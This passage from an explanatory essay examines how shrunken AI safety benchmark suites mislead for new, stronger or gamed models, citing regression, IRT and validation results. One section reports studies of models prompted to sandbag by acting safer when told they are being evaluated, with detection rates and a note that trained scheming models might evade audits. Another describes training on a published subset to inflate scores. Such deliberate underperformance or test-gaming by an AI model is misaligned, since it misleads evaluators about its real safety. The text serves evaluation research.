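| 10 | 99.6% | 10% |
| 5 | 93% | 10% |
| 0 | 2% | 10% |

The plan works very well if the experts mark the right items, but it does worse than random sampling if all the failures lie outside the marked group. Experts should therefore mark items by how much harm an unsafe answer could do. Marking them by how often past models have failed would again leave out requests that every model has refused so far. If experts mark by severity, a failure outside the group may still go unnoticed, but it should be less serious.

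A clean result is also more informative about such a small group. If a model passes all 40, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails at most five of the 100 high-risk items.

The estimate of the average score becomes less accurate, though. It requires weighting each high-risk item by 100/40 = 2.5 and each of the others by 4,900/10 = 490. A single failure among the ten other items therefore raises the estimated failure rate by 9.8 percentage points, while a failure on a high-risk item raises it by only 0.05. If a model fails 10% of the high-risk items and 2% of the others, its overall failure rate is 2.2%, and the estimate has a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 2.1 for 50 random items. About 82% of the time, the model passes all ten of the others and the estimate is close to 0.2%. Otherwise the estimate is about 10% or more, so it is never near the true rate.

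It makes sense to report the high-risk results separately and use a different set of items for the overall score and the ranking. Adding 60 items to the 50 would let the evaluator keep the whole high-risk group, so every failing item in that group would be included.

Finding failures that occur in only a few runs still requires repetition, but repeating a small group of items takes fewer answers than repeating the full suite. If ten high-risk items each fail in 1% of runs, running each of the 40 selected items once has only a 4% chance of showing a failure. Running each one 100 times, for 4,000 answers in total, raises that chance to 95%. Running the full suite once would take 5,000 answers and have a less than 10% chance of showing one of these failures.

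## Models unlike those the reduced suite was built on

Experts can mark an item as high-risk without knowing how any model will answer it. Selecting items based on past answers, however, requires assuming that a new model's answers will relate to one another as the calibration models' answers did. If every past model that refused item 12 also refused items 13 to 31, item 12 can stand in for the whole group only if the next model follows the same pattern. An evaluator can't determine from the response matrix whether it will.

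A model much safer than its predecessors may pass every selected item, and one stripped of its safeguards may fail them all. In either case, the items no longer measure how safe the model is. A model from a new family may be strict about weapons and lax about privacy, although older models were usually strict or lax about both. A developer may also train a model on the published subset, deliberately or accidentally. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shrinking benchmarks, warns that new answer patterns may reduce a subset's coverage and its ability to distinguish between models. Similarly, under the coverage law for condensed training data, the synthetic set has to grow with the variety of training configurations it serves.

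### One item for a group of twenty

Suppose a hypothetical suite has 100 items in five groups of 20, and one group consists of requests for harmful instructions as part of a story. Every calibration model passed either all or none of the items in each group, so the evaluator keeps one item per group and weights each at 20%. The reduced suite reproduces every calibration model's full-suite score exactly.

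A developer whose model fails the story group now trains it on the published story item. If the training fixes only that item, the scores are:

| | Full suite | Reduced suite |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 80% |
| After training | 81% | 100% |

The model now ties with one that passes all 100 items. If the training had instead taught it to refuse harmful requests in any story, both scores would be 100%. The reduced suite gives the same result either way, so it can't distinguish a general improvement from a memorised answer.

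Five items drawn at random after the training would have a 66% chance of including at least one of the 19 remaining failures. Random drawing offers this protection because the developer does not know the items in advance. A published random subset would be as easy to train on as a selected one, and a list of five prompts is easier to train on than a list of 100.

### Predictions at the top and the bottom

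Estimates can also go wrong without any targeted training, because many methods use a regression to predict the full score from the reduced one. Suppose the calibration models' full scores average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the reduced suite adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A calibration model with a very high reduced score has probably had some luck, so the best linear prediction of its full score is closer to the average:

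$$\hat{F} = 60 + \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5^2}(R - 60) = 60 + 0.8\,(R - 60)$$

Here $R$ is the reduced score in percent. This correction makes predictions more accurate for models like the calibration models. But on average it predicts 88% for a new model with a true score of 95%, and 28% for one with a true score of 20%.

Bowyer and colleagues found that their own method, which selects items by relevance and redundancy and then applies kernel ridge regression, tended to predict scores that were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. They advise against using such subsets for models significantly better or worse than the calibration models, because such models may pass or fail every selected item. In safety testing, overestimating the weakest models is the more dangerous error because it makes a very unsafe model look safer than it is.

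Estimating ability with IRT doesn't solve the problem. Item X in the earlier example, with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0, gives one unit of information about a model with an ability of 0. At an ability of 4, it gives about 0.0013 units, so getting one unit would take about 750 such items. A fixed test built for today's models could become nearly useless for ranking much safer models.

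### Eleven methods tested on stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much accuracy benchmark prediction methods lose on better models. They compared 11 methods on 19 capability benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. Each tested model answered only 50 items. In one experiment, they calibrated the methods on a random 75% of the models and tested them on the other 25%. In the other, they calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%, to imitate evaluating new frontier models. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

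The simplest baseline was the average score on 50 random items. A second baseline also used random items but fitted a regression to the calibration models' results. These are some of the average errors in a model's score, in percentage points:

| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
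| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| IRT combined with anchor points (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected predictions (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On the random split, regression on randomly chosen items beats most of the methods that select items carefully. On stronger models, the same regression with 50 items has an error of 13.6 points, about three times the plain average's 4.6. With 200 items, the regression's error falls only to 11.1 points, while the plain average's falls to 2.0. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the regression's learned relationship between items and scores, which no longer holds for the stronger models.

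Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that beat the plain average on stronger models overall, and it did so on 18 of 19 benchmarks. Like the estimator that Kawano and colleagues describe, it uses a random sample to correct predictions based on past models' answers. If those answers predict the new model's answers poorly, the estimate is about as accurate as the plain average. AIPW's gain over the plain average was only 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200.

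Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each tested model was to the calibration models. For two models, they compared the share of items with the same result, $c_{obs}$, with the share expected if their results were unrelated, $c_{exp}$:

$$\frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Two models that each pass 80% of items should agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. For nearly every method except plain random sampling, the errors tended to be larger for models less similar to the calibration models.

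The paper incorrectly concludes that random sampling with twice as many items outperforms every other method, even on the random split. The average error on that split was 3.3 points for 100 random items and 2.7 for the best method with 50. The claim does hold for stronger models, where the error was 3.1 points for 100 random items and 4.0 for AIPW with 50.

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with 30 calibration models and subsets of 10%, and also measured rankings. They used seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Their Kendall's tau values convert directly into the share of model pairs in the wrong order:

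| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Wrong pairs, similar models | Wrong pairs, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own method | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| GP-IRT | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 13% | 16% |
| Random items | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

The method that best ranks models similar to those the reduced suite was built on puts the most pairs in the wrong order when the models are stronger. An evaluator who chose it for its results on a random split would have ranked the stronger models more accurately with randomly chosen items.

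Whether a model comes from a new family seems to matter much less than whether it performs at a new level. When Bowyer and colleagues held out one family at a time, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen models, their method's error rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points, and its rank correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.91. However, the calibration pool still contained many other families, and a narrower pool can weaken the correlation. With 30 items, the method in *Learning More from Less* reached a correlation of 0.87 using ten varied calibration models, but 0.69 when the calibration models came only from the Llama and InternVL families.

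### Relatives on both sides of the split

Both IRT studies of safety suites tested their methods on random splits of existing models. Spagliardi and colleagues held out 10 models at a time, so on a suite with 77 models, any given relative of a held-out model has an 88% chance of being in the calibration set. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out a quarter of their models. If a held-out model has three close relatives, the chance that at least one is in the calibration set is about 98%. Their collection also includes two catalogue entries that appear to be the same model under different names, so a random split can put the same model in both the calibration and held-out sets.

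A good result on such a split shows that the reduced suite works for models from the same period that refuse in the same ways, but the next model may differ. The collection of 192 models already lacks Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models compared in the cheating example. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the selected items will stay informative for future models.

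Splitting models by release date is closer to how evaluators will use a reduced suite. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks, starts with 39 models with known release dates and sets aside the ten newest as test models. It then removes two older models related to the test models, which leaves 27 for calibration.

Some results from splitting models by date are encouraging. Rubinstein and colleagues calibrated DISCO on models from before 13 January 2024 and tested it on later ones, and the rank correlation was 0.987, compared with 0.986 for a random split. They consider splits by performance an artificial stress test, and I agree that testing only the top 30% after calibrating on the weaker half is harsher than many real updates. But the later models in their date split were only the newest tenth of 424 open models from one leaderboard, and many were probably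 variants of earlier ones. They also say that DISCO's main limitation is its sensitivity to shifts in the model population, for example from new training methods.

The advantage over random items was much smaller in *Learning More from Less*, which calibrated on ten of the 30 oldest models and tested on all newer models. With 30 items, the rank correlation was 0.845 for random selection, 0.797 for anchor points, 0.835 for GP-IRT, and 0.853 for the paper's own method. The last two methods did better on score estimates, with errors of about 5 points, compared with 6 for random selection.

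Choosing whole benchmarks may be safer than choosing items, because a benchmark's average depends less on any single answer. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) selected five of 14 benchmarks using the 132 oldest models in its collection. This selection ranked 55 newer models with a correlation of 0.989. However, random sets of five average about 0.97, so the choice of benchmarks could make little difference.

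### Models that act safer during a test

A model may also answer the reduced suite differently from how it behaves in ordinary use. This is a form of sandbagging, which means deliberately misrepresenting one's abilities or behaviour in a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect it from unusual answer patterns.

Suppose a model of a given ability has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 20% chance of passing a hard one. The chance that it passes only the easy item is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the chance that it passes only the hard one is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Both patterns give the same score, but the second is suspicious. A person-fit statistic takes the probability of the model's actual result on each item, adds up the logarithms, and compares the total with the typical total for a model of that ability.

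The researchers used 196 HarmBench items. In the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction applied to every item in some runs (uniform sandbagging), only to the model's weakest category of harm in others (targeted), and only when a particular phrase appeared in the rest (triggered). The researchers set the alarm threshold so that it would flag 10% of 171 models without such instructions.

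| Type of sandbagging | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Triggered | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Uniform | 11 of 31 | 35% |

A model that becomes more cautious on every item mostly looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability, so its pattern is not unusual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues catch more of these cases by comparing a model's estimated ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of each type. But a newly released model has no earlier estimate, so only the test for unusual patterns can be used, and it misses most uniform sandbagging.

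If one model in 100 used targeted sandbagging, most flags would be false alarms, because auditing 1,000 models would flag about nine of the ten that sandbagged and 99 of the 990 that didn't. A flag can also mean that a new model's safety training has produced an honest but unfamiliar pattern of answers. Either way, the evaluator has good reason to run the full suite.

Some reduced suites would make this audit impossible. If a model has a 50% chance of passing every item, all answer patterns are equally probable, so none can look unusual. Adaptive tests choose items for which the chance is close to 50%. To use the audit, an evaluator therefore has to include items the model should almost certainly pass or fail, although these add little to the ranking.

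The main limitation is that these models were prompted, not trained, to sandbag. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that prompted models may be easier to catch than scheming ones, and that their experiments don't show whether the audit would detect a model trained to evade it. A developer with access to the item parameters could train a model to produce an ordinary pattern of answers.

### A validation procedure

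An evaluator can test a reduced suite against most of these problems before relying on it:

1. Set aside the ten newest models and remove their older relatives from the calibration set.
2. Select the items and fit any regression using only the remaining models.
3. Repeat with earlier cutoff dates, and then with each family held out in turn.
4. Compare the results with at least 1,000 random subsets of the same size, scored both by a plain average and with the same regression.
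5. Count how many pairs of top models change order or become tied, grouped by the gap between their full scores.

The second step includes dropping items on which all models agree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose which items to drop using all their models, including the held-out ones, so an item that only a held-out model failed would have stayed in. In practice, the evaluator would have dropped that item before the new model existed.

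A single cutoff date is not enough. If ten held-out models give a rank correlation of 0.90, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.98, even if we treat the models as independent. The best method can also change with the date. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which chooses whole benchmarks, tested four cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2026. Facility location was far ahead at the earliest cutoff, and a method based on explained variance was significantly ahead at the two latest.

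Once the reduced suite is in use, the evaluator should keep checking it by running the full suite on some new models, for example every tenth one, and on any model that passes nearly all the selected items or has an unusual answer pattern. Hosted models also need occasional retesting, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one hosted model's results differed on 34% of TruthfulQA items after two months, when they expected only about 2% to differ through ordinary variation.

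Every new model should also answer a fresh random draw of hidden items. Suppose the full suite has 5,000 items and the draw has 50. A model that gets a perfect score on the published subset but fails 19% of the full suite, like the one trained on the story item, would pass all 50 hidden items less than once in 10,000 draws. A model that fails 1% of the suite would still pass all 50 about 60% of the time, so this check detects a badly wrong score but not a rare failure.

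The evaluator needs to rotate hidden items, because testing a company's model through its own interface also shows the company the prompts. At 50 items per round, a suite of 5,000 lasts 100 rounds, or fewer if the evaluator also retires close variants of each used prompt. Models that will be compared directly should get the same items, which makes it easier to rank them correctly.

These checks reduce the saving. If nine of every ten models answer 50 fixed and 50 hidden items and the tenth answers all 5,000, the average is 590 items per model. That is about 12% of the full suite, compared with 1% for the fixed items alone, before counting calibration.
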